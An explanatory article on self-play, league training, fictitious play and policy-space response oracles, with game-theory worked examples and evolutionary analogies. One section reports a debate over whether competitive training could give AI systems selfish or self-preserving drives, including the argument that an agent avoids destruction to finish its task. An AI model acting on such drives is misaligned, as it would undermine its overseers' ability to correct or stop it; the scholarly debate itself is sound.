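# Self-play leagues and co-training: competition among variants of a model

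## What competition among model variants means

Self-play and co-training are machine learning methods in which a model improves by competing or interacting with other models that are also learning, often earlier copies of itself. The strongest Go programs learned this way, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league of rival agents. More recently, researchers have applied the idea to language models, for instance by having one model set problems for another to solve.

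Developers train most neural networks by improving a single model step by step against a fixed objective. When other models join the training, how well a strategy works depends on which models are in the pool. This makes the training more like natural selection, where the success of a parasite or a mating tactic also depends on the rest of the population. How close the resemblance is, and what kinds of goals the competition rewards, are relevant to a dispute about whether AI systems could acquire the selfish drives of evolved animals.

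### Training one model

An agent is a program that acts in an environment, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, which uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn what the agent observes into an action. A reward is a number that scores the result, such as +1 for a won game and −1 for a lost one.

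Write θ for the full list of parameters and J(θ) for the average reward that the policy earns with them. The gradient, ∇J(θ), is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the average reward would rise if that parameter alone went up a little. A training step moves every parameter a short way along its slope:

θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ)

Here α sets the length of the step. To reduce an error instead of raising a reward, developers step in the opposite direction, which is why the method is called gradient descent. The first stage of a language model's training uses this method, with an error that measures how poorly the model predicted the next piece of text.

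Training that involves only one model can be called single-trajectory training, because each step overwrites the previous parameters and they follow a single path over the whole run. Developers often launch several runs with different settings and keep the best, which is a kind of selection, but the runs don't interact and one run's score doesn't affect another's.

In self-play, the agent's average reward, J(θ, φ), depends on both its own parameters θ and its opponent's parameters φ. The trainer sets φ to a copy of the agent's current or recent parameters, takes a gradient step on θ alone, and refreshes the copy after a while, so the objective changes as the agent trains. In symmetric games where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent's average score against an exact copy of itself is zero however well it plays, so that score cannot show whether training is working. Self-play schemes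 differ in which copies they use as opponents, and *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) compares several of them.

A league widens the choice of opponents to a pool of current agents and frozen past ones. Co-training is a looser term for any setup where two or more models train together and each one's reward depends on the others' behaviour. The models don't have to be copies of one another or compete.

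### Best responses and equilibria

A payoff matrix lists what a player earns for each combination of choices. For rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win, it looks like this:

| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum, since whatever one player gains the other loses. Suppose an opponent plays rock 60% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 10%. The average payoff of each reply is then:

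- rock: −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2
- paper: +0.6 − 0.1 = +0.5
- scissors: −0.6 + 0.3 = −0.3

Paper is the best response, meaning the policy that scores highest against this opponent. It earns half a point per round, which is the opponent's exploitability.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time, so every reply earns zero on average. An equilibrium strategy is an ideal defense in a two-player zero-sum game because a player who uses it cannot lose on average. But in rock-paper-scissors, that player also wins nothing on average against an opponent who favors rock, whom a player who always chose paper would beat.

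In a transitive game, beating a player implies beating everyone that player beats, so a policy that keeps defeating its predecessor keeps getting stronger. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive because paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but paper loses to scissors. In a game with cycles like this, a policy can defeat each predecessor and still end up back at an earlier strategy.

### When success depends on the crowd

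The same three numbers describe a population. Imagine a large group of animals in which 60% always play rock, 30% paper and 10% scissors, and in which they meet at random and leave offspring according to their winnings. Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a variant's success depends on how common the other variants are, and here it plainly does. The standard model is the replicator equation:

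dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

where xᵢ is the share of variant i in the population, fᵢ is its average payoff against the population as it stands, and f̄ is the mean payoff of everyone. A variant's share therefore grows, in proportion to its size, at its payoff minus the population mean.

In the example, the mean payoff is 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = 0. Paper's share rises at a rate of 0.15, while rock's falls at 0.12 and scissors' at 0.03. Moving the population forward one unit of time in a single step gives 48% rock, 45% paper and 7% scissors. A second step gives roughly 30%, 63% and 7%. Paper now earns about +0.23, but scissors earns +0.34 because paper is so common. Scissors will spread next, and then rock. In continuous time, the product of the three shares stays constant, so no variant dies out or takes over, and the population circles the equal mixture forever.

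If each variant's payoff fᵢ were constant, the variant with the highest payoff would take over and selection would stop.

Male side-blotched lizards play a similar game in nature. They come in three forms: some hold large territories with many females, some guard a single female, and some mimic females to sneak matings from the other two. None completely displaces the others. But frequency dependence does not always protect variety. Predators learn to avoid a common warning colour faster than a rare one, so animals with the common colour are eaten less often than newcomers with unusual colours.

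### The Red Queen

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen used this sort of dependence to explain why, in the fossil record, a group's chance of extinction did not seem to fall with its age, as one might expect if species simply became better adapted to their surroundings. He proposed that those surroundings consist largely of other organisms, which also evolve. When one species improves, another improves in response, so everyone has to keep changing to hold their place. This is called the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that in her country one must run hard just to stay put. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) notes that the fossil evidence has since been challenged, while the idea of perpetual evolution driven by enemies has thrived.

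The name "Red Queen" now covers dynamics that look quite different. *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?*, a paper on models of hosts and parasites, distinguishes fluctuating selection, in which the abundances of existing types oscillate, from arms races, in which new and better types spread through the whole population one after another. Brockhurst and colleagues make the same distinction and add a third mode, the chase, in which a victim species evolves away from its exploiter across many traits and the exploiter follows.

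In fluctuating dynamics, parasites adapt to the most common host type, a rare type escapes them and multiplies, and the parasites then adapt to that one. The cycle resembles rock-paper-scissors, and neither side ends up better in any general sense. Researchers tested for this with water fleas and a bacterial parasite. They revived dormant stages of both from layers of pond mud, then exposed the hosts to parasites from earlier, contemporary and later layers. On average the parasites infected hosts of their own time best, whereas in a straightforward arms race the parasites from later layers should have infected them best. Anyone who has saved old versions of a trained agent can run the same kind of test by playing them against new ones.

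Escalating competition raises ability, at least in the contested trait. For example, more toxin in newts selects for more resistance in the garter snakes that eat them. But these races can also settle into a stable balance, drive one side extinct, or reverse when extreme traits become too harmful to their bearers. Brockhurst and colleagues describe laboratory work on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it. At first, resistance and infectivity both escalated. Then resistance became more harmful to the bacteria's fitness, which slowed their response, and both species shifted to a steady turnover of specialised types with no further rise in either trait. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance reduces fitness more, this turnover appeared from the start. The same two opponents can therefore escalate or cycle depending on the conditions, so the presence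 of a rival does not guarantee escalation.

Whether change is perpetual also depends on the kind of rivalry. Species that compete for the same food tend to evolve into separate niches, which weakens the pressure between them. The review finds perpetual change more likely between exploiter and victim, and then mostly when the stakes are about equal. Predators and prey often don't meet that condition, because the prey risks its life in a hunt while the predator risks only a meal.

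### The argument from missing rivals

Several writers have argued that we need not fear power-hungry machines because AI systems did not develop through natural selection. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 *Scientific American* article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argues that intelligence and the wish to dominate go together in primates because of how primates evolved. Zador and LeCun say that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they did not need a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

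In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich respond to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition among AI developers meets the formal conditions for natural selection and will therefore favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich accept that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and that altruism evolves only in special circumstances. But they argue that AI development is more like dog breeding than life in the wild, because people decide which systems get a successor and can select for docility. They give the example of GPT-4, which did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild with other language models and leaving slightly varied copies of itself.

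Boudry's 2026 essay *What Does AI Want?* deals more closely with training than that example, which concerns the succession of products. Boudry writes that genes have "interests" because their future prevalence depends on what they do, through a feedback loop of differential replication. A deployed language model that deceives a user has nothing comparable at stake, because its propagation does not depend on the deception succeeding. Boudry quotes the technologist Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures".

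The simplest form of the argument is that evolution makes variants compete, but a model trained by gradient descent along a single trajectory never had a rival, so it never gained from traits that help only by putting a rival at a disadvantage.

Blind mutation and selection can amount to much the same search as gradient training, provided that the fitness function f stays fixed. Suppose a parent with parameters θ produces an offspring with parameters θ + ε, where ε is a tiny random mutation, equally likely in every direction, and only one of the two survives. If the offspring's chance of survival is one half plus an amount proportional to its fitness advantage, that chance is about ½ + k ε·∇f(θ), where k measures the strength of selection. The average change per generation is then kσ²∇f(θ), where σ² is the variance of the mutation in each parameter, so each generation takes a noisy gradient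 step. When fitness depends on the rest of the population, this equivalence no longer holds, and self-play is a closer comparison than ordinary training.

However, the absence of rivals offers only limited reassurance. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a robot sent across a street for coffee will avoid trucks even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is smashed. Boudry and Friederich expressly leave this argument aside. Another page on the site, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, argues that humans owe friendship and honesty to particular pressures of ancestral life, and to the fact that a small genome had to build a whole brain and could not spell out a complete guide to lying. Gradient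 descent adjusts every parameter directly and has room for far more patterns. On this view, even a perfect copy of the ancestral environment would not produce human-like values, which is a reason not to expect competition alone to reproduce the vices or virtues that evolution gave humans.

Researchers also disagree about how reassuring human control is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its outward behaviour, which limits their chances of catching rare catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts that breeders will have to rely on behaviour, but points out that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics.

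In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In a league, researchers control reproduction but only partly control the selection pressures. They start, copy and switch off the agents, so the agents are domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's criterion. But researchers typically specify only that winning is good, and which traits win depends largely on the other agents, so they may not know beforehand what temperament the winners will have.

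### Four features to look for

Natural selection comes in degrees. Boudry and Friederich start from the biologist Richard Lewontin's minimal conditions for it, which are variation, differences in fitness, and heredity. They then follow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in treating populations as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Four features are the most useful for judging how Darwinian a training design is, and a design can have some of them without the others.

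A variant's payoff may depend on its opponents. Lewontin's conditions do not require this, but Red Queen dynamics do, and they also require that a change of opponents can change how the variants rank. If tougher opponents lower every variant's payoff by the same amount, the loss cancels out of fᵢ − f̄ in the replicator equation and the same variant wins as before.

Variants of a model may coexist in a training pool, as different types do in a wild population. The wild types all keep adapting, but a training pool often consists largely of frozen copies, which influence which strategies succeed but cannot adapt in response. These copies have no close counterpart in nature, where extinct types do not return to compete with their descendants.

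Differential copying means that successful variants multiply and replace unsuccessful ones. Gradient training alone does not do this, because an agent can lose every game, stay in the pool and learn from its losses. Population-based training adds differential copying by training several agents at once and periodically replacing weak agents with altered copies of strong ones.

Variation is inherited when copies differ somewhat from their source and pass those differences on. Lewontin's conditions don't specify where the differences come from, so changes that a gradient steers towards higher reward still qualify, though Boudry and Friederich would consider the process less Darwinian the more directed it is. A copied network starts with everything its source has learned, whereas among animals a skilled hunter's offspring must learn to hunt. In plain self-play against the latest copy, the payoff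 depends on the opponent and each version inherits from the one before, but there is only one lineage, so no variant spreads at another's expense.

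## Rock-paper-scissors: cycling in self-play and the remedy of fictitious play

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by self-play, and each new version is the best response to the one before it. If the first version always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version wins every round against its predecessor, so a developer who tracked only that score would see steady success. But the agent's exploitability stays at one point per round however long training runs, because some simple opponent can beat each version in every round.

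This cycling happens because the procedure doesn't keep older opponents. Once the agent moves from rock to paper, its next version trains only against paper, and nothing penalises it for losing to rock.

### Replying to the whole record

The mathematician George W. Brown described a remedy, fictitious play, in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation and published it in 1951. Each player assumes the opponent will pick its next move at random from its own past moves, and chooses the best response. Brown intended this as a way to solve zero-sum games.

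In the table below, two players start with rock and follow the same rule, so they always make the same move and share one record. The last three columns show the points each move would score if played once against every past move in the record. Rock's total, for example, is the number of scissors in the record minus the number of papers. The players next choose the move with the highest total, and on a tie they keep their current move.

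| Round | Move | Record so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Rock's total | Paper's total | Scissors' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3 | +1 | +2 |
| 5 | scissors | 1, 3, 1 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| 6 | scissors | 1, 3, 2 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| 7 | scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 0 | −2 | +2 |
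| 8 | scissors | 1, 3, 4 | +1 | −3 | +2 |
| 9 | scissors | 1, 3, 5 | +2 | −4 | +2 |
| 10 | scissors | 1, 3, 6 | +3 | −5 | +2 |
| 11 | rock | 2, 3, 6 | +3 | −4 | +1 |

The moves still come in the order rock, paper, scissors, but the runs get longer. Paper lasts three rounds and scissors six. If the table went on, rock would last nine rounds, paper twelve and scissors fifteen. After ten rounds the record is 10% rock, 30% paper and 60% scissors, and a best response to it earns 0.3 points per round. After 64 rounds the shares are 44%, 23% and 33%, and the best response earns 0.11. That figure takes about 6,700 rounds to fall to 0.01, when every share is within about one percentage point of a third. Each run is only three rounds longer than the last while the record keeps growing, so each run shifts the shares by less.

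The length of the runs depends on the rule for ties. If the players switched whenever another move tied with their current one, the runs would settle at three rounds each and the shares would approach one third much faster.

Fictitious play makes only the players' average play over all rounds hard to exploit. In round 10 both players choose scissors, and anyone who knew their rule could beat them with rock. A developer who wants a safe policy has to use the average of all the versions, because the latest version is no less exploitable than earlier ones.

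Brown conjectured that fictitious play works in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, and Robinson (1951) proved it in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*. The value of such a game, v, is the average payoff the first player earns when both play optimally. After t rounds, v lies between two numbers. The upper one is the most the first player could earn per round by replying optimally to the second player's record. The lower one is what the first player would earn per round by drawing moves from their own record while the second player replied optimally. Robinson showed that both numbers converge to v as t grows. In rock-paper-scissors, v is zero, and after ten rounds the two numbers are +0.3 and −0.3.

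Robinson's proof is by induction on the size of the game. It divides play into long stretches and tracks the gap between the two bounds, measured in total points. If some move is never a best reply during a stretch, the players are playing a smaller game without that move, for which the theorem already holds, so the gap grows very little. If every move is a best reply at some time in the stretch, the gap at the end of the stretch is at most four times its length multiplied by the largest payoff. Either way, the gap grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the gap per round shrinks to zero.

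Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown had the players update in turn, whereas almost all later work has them update at the same time. Robinson's proof covers both versions, but outside zero-sum games the difference can matter. For example, two people who want to meet might each choose between the same two cafés. If they start at different cafés and both switch at once, they miss each other again, but if they take turns, the first switch brings them together.

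Outside zero-sum games, fictitious play can also fail to converge to an equilibrium at all. Lloyd Shapley gave an example in 1964 with three moves per player. In a common version, the moves are arranged in a circle. The first player scores a point for matching the second, the second scores a point for being one step ahead of the first, and otherwise neither scores. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probabilities. Under fictitious play, the players chase each other around the circle in runs that grow by a roughly constant factor. Each new run is therefore long enough to shift the averages substantially, so the averages keep circling the equilibrium without converging to it. This means fictitious play isn't guaranteed to converge in co-training, where the models' rewards often don't sum to zero.

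### Games that mix skill and cycles

Few games are as purely cyclic as rock-paper-scissors. In chess, a grandmaster beats nearly everyone a novice beats, though some strong players have trouble with particular opponents. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved that any symmetric zero-sum game between agents can be separated into a transitive part, in which players can be ranked by skill, and a cyclic part, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

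Write φ(v, w) for the score of an agent with parameters v against an agent with parameters w. In a symmetric zero-sum game, φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). Balduzzi and colleagues use a strict definition of a transitive game, in which every agent has a rating f and the score is simply the difference in ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a cyclic game, every agent's scores average zero over all possible opponents, so an agent that beats some opponents must lose to others. A theorem states that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game.

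The two parts are easy to calculate. An agent's rating is its average score against all opponents, including itself, and the cyclic part is what remains of each score after subtracting the difference in ratings. Suppose paper beats rock by three points and the other wins are still worth one. Rock's average is (0 − 3 + 1)/3 = −2/3, paper's is +2/3, and scissors' is 0.

| Match | Score | Difference in ratings | Cyclic remainder |
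|---|---|---|---|
| paper against rock | +3 | +4/3 | +5/3 |
| scissors against paper | +1 | −2/3 | +5/3 |
| rock against scissors | +1 | −2/3 | +5/3 |

This game combines a contest of skill, in which paper is strongest, with ordinary rock-paper-scissors for stakes of 5/3. The cyclic stakes outweigh the differences in skill, so an agent that replies to its latest version still cycles. The split between skill and cycle depends on how much weight each opponent gets in the average, and a different pool of opponents would give different ratings.

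In a purely transitive game, the direction of steepest improvement is the same against every opponent, so an agent could train against any fixed opponent. Self-play becomes useful when the score is a probability of winning. In the Elo model, which chess organisations use to rate players, this probability depends on the difference in ratings but levels off when the difference is large, so an agent gets almost no gradient from playing an opponent it nearly always beats. Self-play keeps the opponent at the agent's level, where small improvements still change the probability of winning. But it relies on the assumption that a version that beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones, which can be false when the game has a cyclic part.

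### One network going in circles

Balduzzi and colleagues give a simple game, the disc game, that has no transitive part at all. Each agent is a point in a disc centred on the origin, so it has just two parameters. An agent at v = (v₁, v₂) scores

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

against an agent at w = (w₁, w₂). Geometrically, v wins if it lies less than half a turn clockwise from w. Three agents spaced evenly around a circle therefore form a game of rock-paper-scissors.

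To find the self-play gradient, hold the opponent w fixed and differentiate the score with respect to v₁ and v₂. This gives (w₂, −w₁). In self-play the opponent is a copy of the agent, so setting w = v gives (v₂, −v₁). That arrow is at right angles to the line from the origin to the agent and points clockwise. A training step of size α moves the agent to

v′ = (v₁ + αv₂, v₂ − αv₁)

and the new version's score against the old one is α(v₁² + v₂²). This is positive everywhere except at the origin, so every version beats the last. But the agent is only moving round the origin. Starting from (1, 0) with α = 0.1, it turns by about 5.7 degrees per step. After some 32 steps it has gone half way round and roughly draws with its original version. For the next 31 or so steps it loses to that version, while continuing to beat its immediate predecessor every time.

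With very small steps, the path is a circle. Larger steps also push the agent outwards, since each step multiplies its squared distance from the origin by 1 + α². In the example, the agent is about 37% further out after one full turn, if the disc is large enough. The agent gets worse as it moves outwards, because the most an opponent can win against it is proportional to its distance from the origin. The origin is the equilibrium, since nobody can beat an agent there, but self-play never approaches it.

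Averaging helps here too. The score is linear in the opponent's position, so playing against randomly drawn past versions gives the same expected score as playing against a single opponent at their average position. For an agent that moves round a circle, this average approaches the centre. However, averaging the parameters of two poker-playing neural networks doesn't generally produce a network that plays the average of their strategies.

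The disc game involves one network and a copy of it, with no population of variants. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) gives a more general result about cycling. It covers two players who each keep a running total of what every action would have earned so far. Each player chooses the mix of actions that maximizes this total minus a penalty, which discourages putting all the weight on a few actions. Without the penalty, this would be fictitious play. Different penalties give different learning methods, including versions of gradient descent.

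Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that if a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every action, these players' strategies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often, from almost every starting point. Only the strategies' averages over time converge to an equilibrium. This result holds even if the two players use different penalties, and it extends to networks of competitors who play zero-sum games in pairs.

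For one choice of penalty, the players' strategies obey the replicator equation from the previous section, where xᵢ is now the probability that a single player chooses action i. In rock-paper-scissors, the product of the two players' six probabilities stays constant, as the product of the three shares did in the animal population. The product is greatest at the equilibrium, so players who start anywhere else never reach it.

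The theorem has limits. If every equilibrium leaves out certain actions, the players gradually drop those actions and cycle among the rest. If the only equilibrium consists of a single action for each player, they converge to it. The proof also assumes learning is continuous, but real training takes finite steps, which can push strategies outwards as in the disc game. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends the results on cycles to a large class of games whose payoffs are more complicated functions of the players' parameters, which is closer to how neural networks work.

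Cycling therefore requires only an opponent that changes in response. It can happen without variants coexisting or successful variants multiplying, so the return of old strategies during a training run is not by itself evidence of natural selection among variants.

### Fictitious self-play in poker

Rock-paper-scissors has three moves, so the average of past play is just three numbers. A complete poker strategy specifies what to do in every situation a player might face, and the number of such strategies grows exponentially with the number of situations. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) shows how to apply Brown's idea without listing every strategy.

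They describe a strategy by the probability of each action in each situation, where a situation includes only what the player can know, such as their own cards and the bets so far. Averaging two strategies then takes some care. Suppose a player's record consists half of a strategy that always folds at once and half of one that always raises. If the player has already raised, they must have been using the second strategy, so from that point on the average should copy it entirely. In general, the probability of action a in situation s is proportional to

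λ₁x₁(s)π₁(s, a) + λ₂x₂(s)π₂(s, a)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights of the two strategies, π₁(s, a) and π₂(s, a) are the probabilities they give to the action, and x₁(s) and x₂(s) are the probabilities that each strategy's own choices lead to that situation.

An exact version of the method calculates best responses and averages by going through every state of the game. Fictitious self-play replaces both calculations with learning from samples, in three steps that it repeats:

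1. The agents play a number of games, using a mixture of their average strategies and their latest best responses. Each agent stores its experience against its opponents in one memory and its own behaviour in another.
2. Each agent uses reinforcement learning on the first memory to find an approximate best response. As long as the opponents' average strategies stay fixed, this is an ordinary single-agent problem in which the opponents are part of the environment.
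3. Each agent uses the second memory to update a model of its own average strategy. In the 2015 experiments this meant counting how often it had chosen each action in each situation.

The best responses are only approximate, but earlier theory had shown that fictitious play still converges if the errors shrink to zero over time. The average strategy also changes less and less, so an agent can start from its previous best response instead of learning a new one from scratch. Heinrich and colleagues did not prove that a fixed amount of computation per round is enough.

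In Leduc Hold'em, a tiny form of poker with six cards, the exact method clearly did better. It learned more slowly with 60 cards, because it has to visit every state and the number of states grows with the square of the number of cards. The sampling method did best in a game equivalent to the last betting round of Limit Texas Hold'em, for which an expert player had supplied realistic beliefs about the hidden cards. This game has about ten million states, but only about 4,000 situations that a player can tell apart. After 30 seconds the sampling method had reduced exploitability to 0.11, while the exact method was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds.

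Counting past moves doesn't work in larger games because most situations occur too rarely. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, Heinrich and Silver (2016) therefore gave each agent two neural networks. The first estimates the value of each action from recent games, and the action with the highest estimate serves as the best response. The second learns to imitate the best responses the agent has played throughout training, so it represents the agent's average policy.

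Before each hand, the agent chooses its best-response policy with probability 0.1 and its average policy otherwise. If the agents played only their average policies, they would produce no new examples of best responses for the second network to imitate. The second network's memory is finite, so the agent fills it by reservoir sampling, which gives every example from the agent's history the same chance of being in the memory at any time.

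When Heinrich and Silver replaced the fair sample with a window of recent behaviour, training in Leduc Hold'em diverged. They also tested DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method that had learned to play Atari games, with agents that always played their latest best responses. The resulting policy was highly exploitable, as expected, because good poker requires some randomness. More surprisingly, the average of the DQN agents' policies did not approach an equilibrium either. Heinrich and Silver attribute this to the agents gathering experience from a narrow and abruptly changing set of situations. It seems that the average has to shape the games the agents learn from, and calculating it afterwards is not enough.

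The full method reduced exploitability in Leduc Hold'em to 0.06, a level the exact method typically reaches after about 1,000 rounds. Heinrich and Silver then trained an agent on Limit Texas Hold'em, without any built-in knowledge of poker strategy, and tested it against the top three programs from a 2014 computer poker competition. It lost to all three, by 52, 17 and 14 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths per hand, and expert humans typically win 40 to 60 in high-stakes online games. The agent was thus close to the best programs, which relied on a good deal of expert knowledge.

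These results are now mainly of historical interest, because a program had already beaten expert humans at the game in 2008 and other researchers essentially solved it in 2015 by another method. But the idea of training a model against its past versions remained useful, and AlphaStar's league used a prioritized form of fictitious self-play.

### Fictitious play with language models

*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies Brown's idea to strategies written in ordinary language. Each agent represents one player in a game or negotiation, and all the agents use the same language model with fixed parameters.

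Each agent first writes a strategy based on a description of the situation and its own goals. In every later round, the model summarises each agent's strategies so far, and each agent writes a new strategy as a best response to its opponents' summaries. After four rounds, the model summarises each agent's whole history into a final strategy. The method thus replaces fictitious play's average of past strategies with a summary, and its calculated best response with a written one.

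Shen and colleagues compared nine methods on 13 games and negotiations, including Connect Four, a simple form of poker, liar's dice and bargaining over a sale. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B carried out every written strategy, so that only the quality of the strategies would differ. One score was a method's average payoff against the other eight. The other, robustness, was the lowest payoff of a frozen target over ten rounds in which an attacking model could rewrite its own strategy. The table gives the averages for four of the methods, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also writing the strategies.

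| Method | Payoff against other methods | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| One strategy, written once | 0.500 | 0.355 |
| Reasoning explicitly about what opponents think | 0.527 | 0.369 |
| Replying to the opponents' latest strategies | 0.491 | 0.374 |
| Fictitious play | 0.533 | 0.421 |

Fictitious play has a tiny lead in ordinary matches and a larger one in robustness. This fits the theory, since averaging over past play is a way to become harder to exploit, not necessarily to win more against any particular set of opponents. The attack is a weaker test than measuring true exploitability, though, because a better attacker might find a better response.

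Fictitious play did not lead in Connect Four or tic-tac-toe, where nothing is hidden and a player can work out good moves position by position. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and defecting gives a higher payoff in any single round whatever the other player does. Replying to the latest strategies scored 0.899 against the other methods in this game, while fictitious play scored 0.500. Shen and colleagues explain that the agents that replied to the latest strategies soon always defected. When one reply is best against everything, play doesn't cycle, so averaging doesn't help, and including older strategies in the final summary only dilutes the best reply.

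Robinson's theorem does not guarantee that this method converges, because a summary is not an exact average, a written reply may not be a best response, and some of the games aren't zero-sum. Shen and colleagues leave the question of convergence open. The method also differs from natural selection, although the strategies do depend on one another. Each agent writes its new strategy from the description of the game and the summaries of its opponents instead of revising its previous one, so strategies don't pass on their traits, and none multiplies at another's expense.

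## Resource-allocation games: policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past version of a player the same weight, including early ones too weak to be useful practice. A developer can instead play the saved versions against one another, work out which ones matter, and train the next version mainly against those. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a general method called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. An oracle is any procedure, usually a reinforcement learning run, for finding a strategy that does well against a given mixture of opponents. A survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Policy Space Response Oracles*, counts AlphaStar among the systems that PSRO inspired.

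### The loop

PSRO keeps a pool of policies and repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies in the pool against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game, in which a move consists of picking a policy, and solve it for a mixture that gives each policy a probability.
3. Train a new policy against frozen opponents drawn from this mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the pool and go back to step 1.

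The mixture in step 2 is often a Nash equilibrium of the table, which a computer can find efficiently if the game is zero-sum and has two players. Here is the loop on rock-paper-scissors, starting from a pool that contains only rock:

| Round | Pool | Equilibrium of the pool | Best reply in the full game | Payoff of that reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | all rock | paper | +1 |
| 2 | rock, paper | all paper | scissors | +1 |
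| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | one third each | nothing gains | 0 |

Self-play finds the same three policies in the same order, but then returns to rock and repeats the cycle. PSRO stops in round 3 because rock and paper are still in the pool. Rock has no weight in round 2, since paper beats it, but its weight rises to one third once scissors is added.

Exploitability stays at one point for two rounds and then drops to zero. It doesn't have to fall steadily in larger games either. According to Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, it can even rise until the last round, when the pool finally contains an equilibrium.

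The procedure that turns the table into a mixture is the meta-strategy solver, or solver for short. Lanctot and colleagues showed that several older methods are the same loop with different solvers:

| Method | Mixture that the new policy trains against |
|---|---|
| Iterated best response, a simple form of self-play | only the latest policy |
| Fictitious play | every policy so far, with equal weight |
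| Double oracle | a Nash equilibrium of the pool |

McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced double oracle in 2003 for planning against an adversary. It differs from fictitious play as early as the second round of rock-paper-scissors, when fictitious play adds a second copy of paper. Fictitious play can change the weights only by adding copies. Double oracle sets them directly, so each new training run can be used to look for a new strategy.

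PSRO also allows any other solver. Lanctot and colleagues preferred solvers that give every policy in the pool at least a small probability, because they worried that a policy trained only against an equilibrium would play badly in situations the equilibrium never reaches.

"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning", the 2017 paper that introduced PSRO, reports that agents that simply learn side by side can severely overfit to their training partners. In its laser tag game, two agents with a limited field of view move around a map, and an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam. The researchers trained many pairs in runs that differed only in their random seeds, then matched agents from different runs. On the smallest of three maps, the average combined score fell from 30.4 for training partners to 20.0 for agents from different runs.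 On the largest, it fell from 20.2 to 5.7. With a parallel approximation of PSRO, the drops were much smaller, from 28.2 to 26.6 and from 18.7 to 15.9.

### What the guarantee assumes

PSRO with Nash mixtures reaches an equilibrium of any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, if the solver finds an exact equilibrium of the pool and the oracle always returns a best response. If the best response to the pool's equilibrium is not in the pool, PSRO adds it. This can happen only finitely many times, so eventually the best response is already in the pool. No policy in the pool gains against the pool's equilibrium, and no policy in the game does better than the best response, so the pool's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game.

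Reinforcement learning rarely provides exact best responses, but a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues notes that the oracle only needs some chance of finding a profitable reply whenever one exists. When a training run finds no improvement, though, a developer can't easily tell whether none exists or the run was too short. The survey mentions the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for a mixture that a given amount of training has failed to beat.

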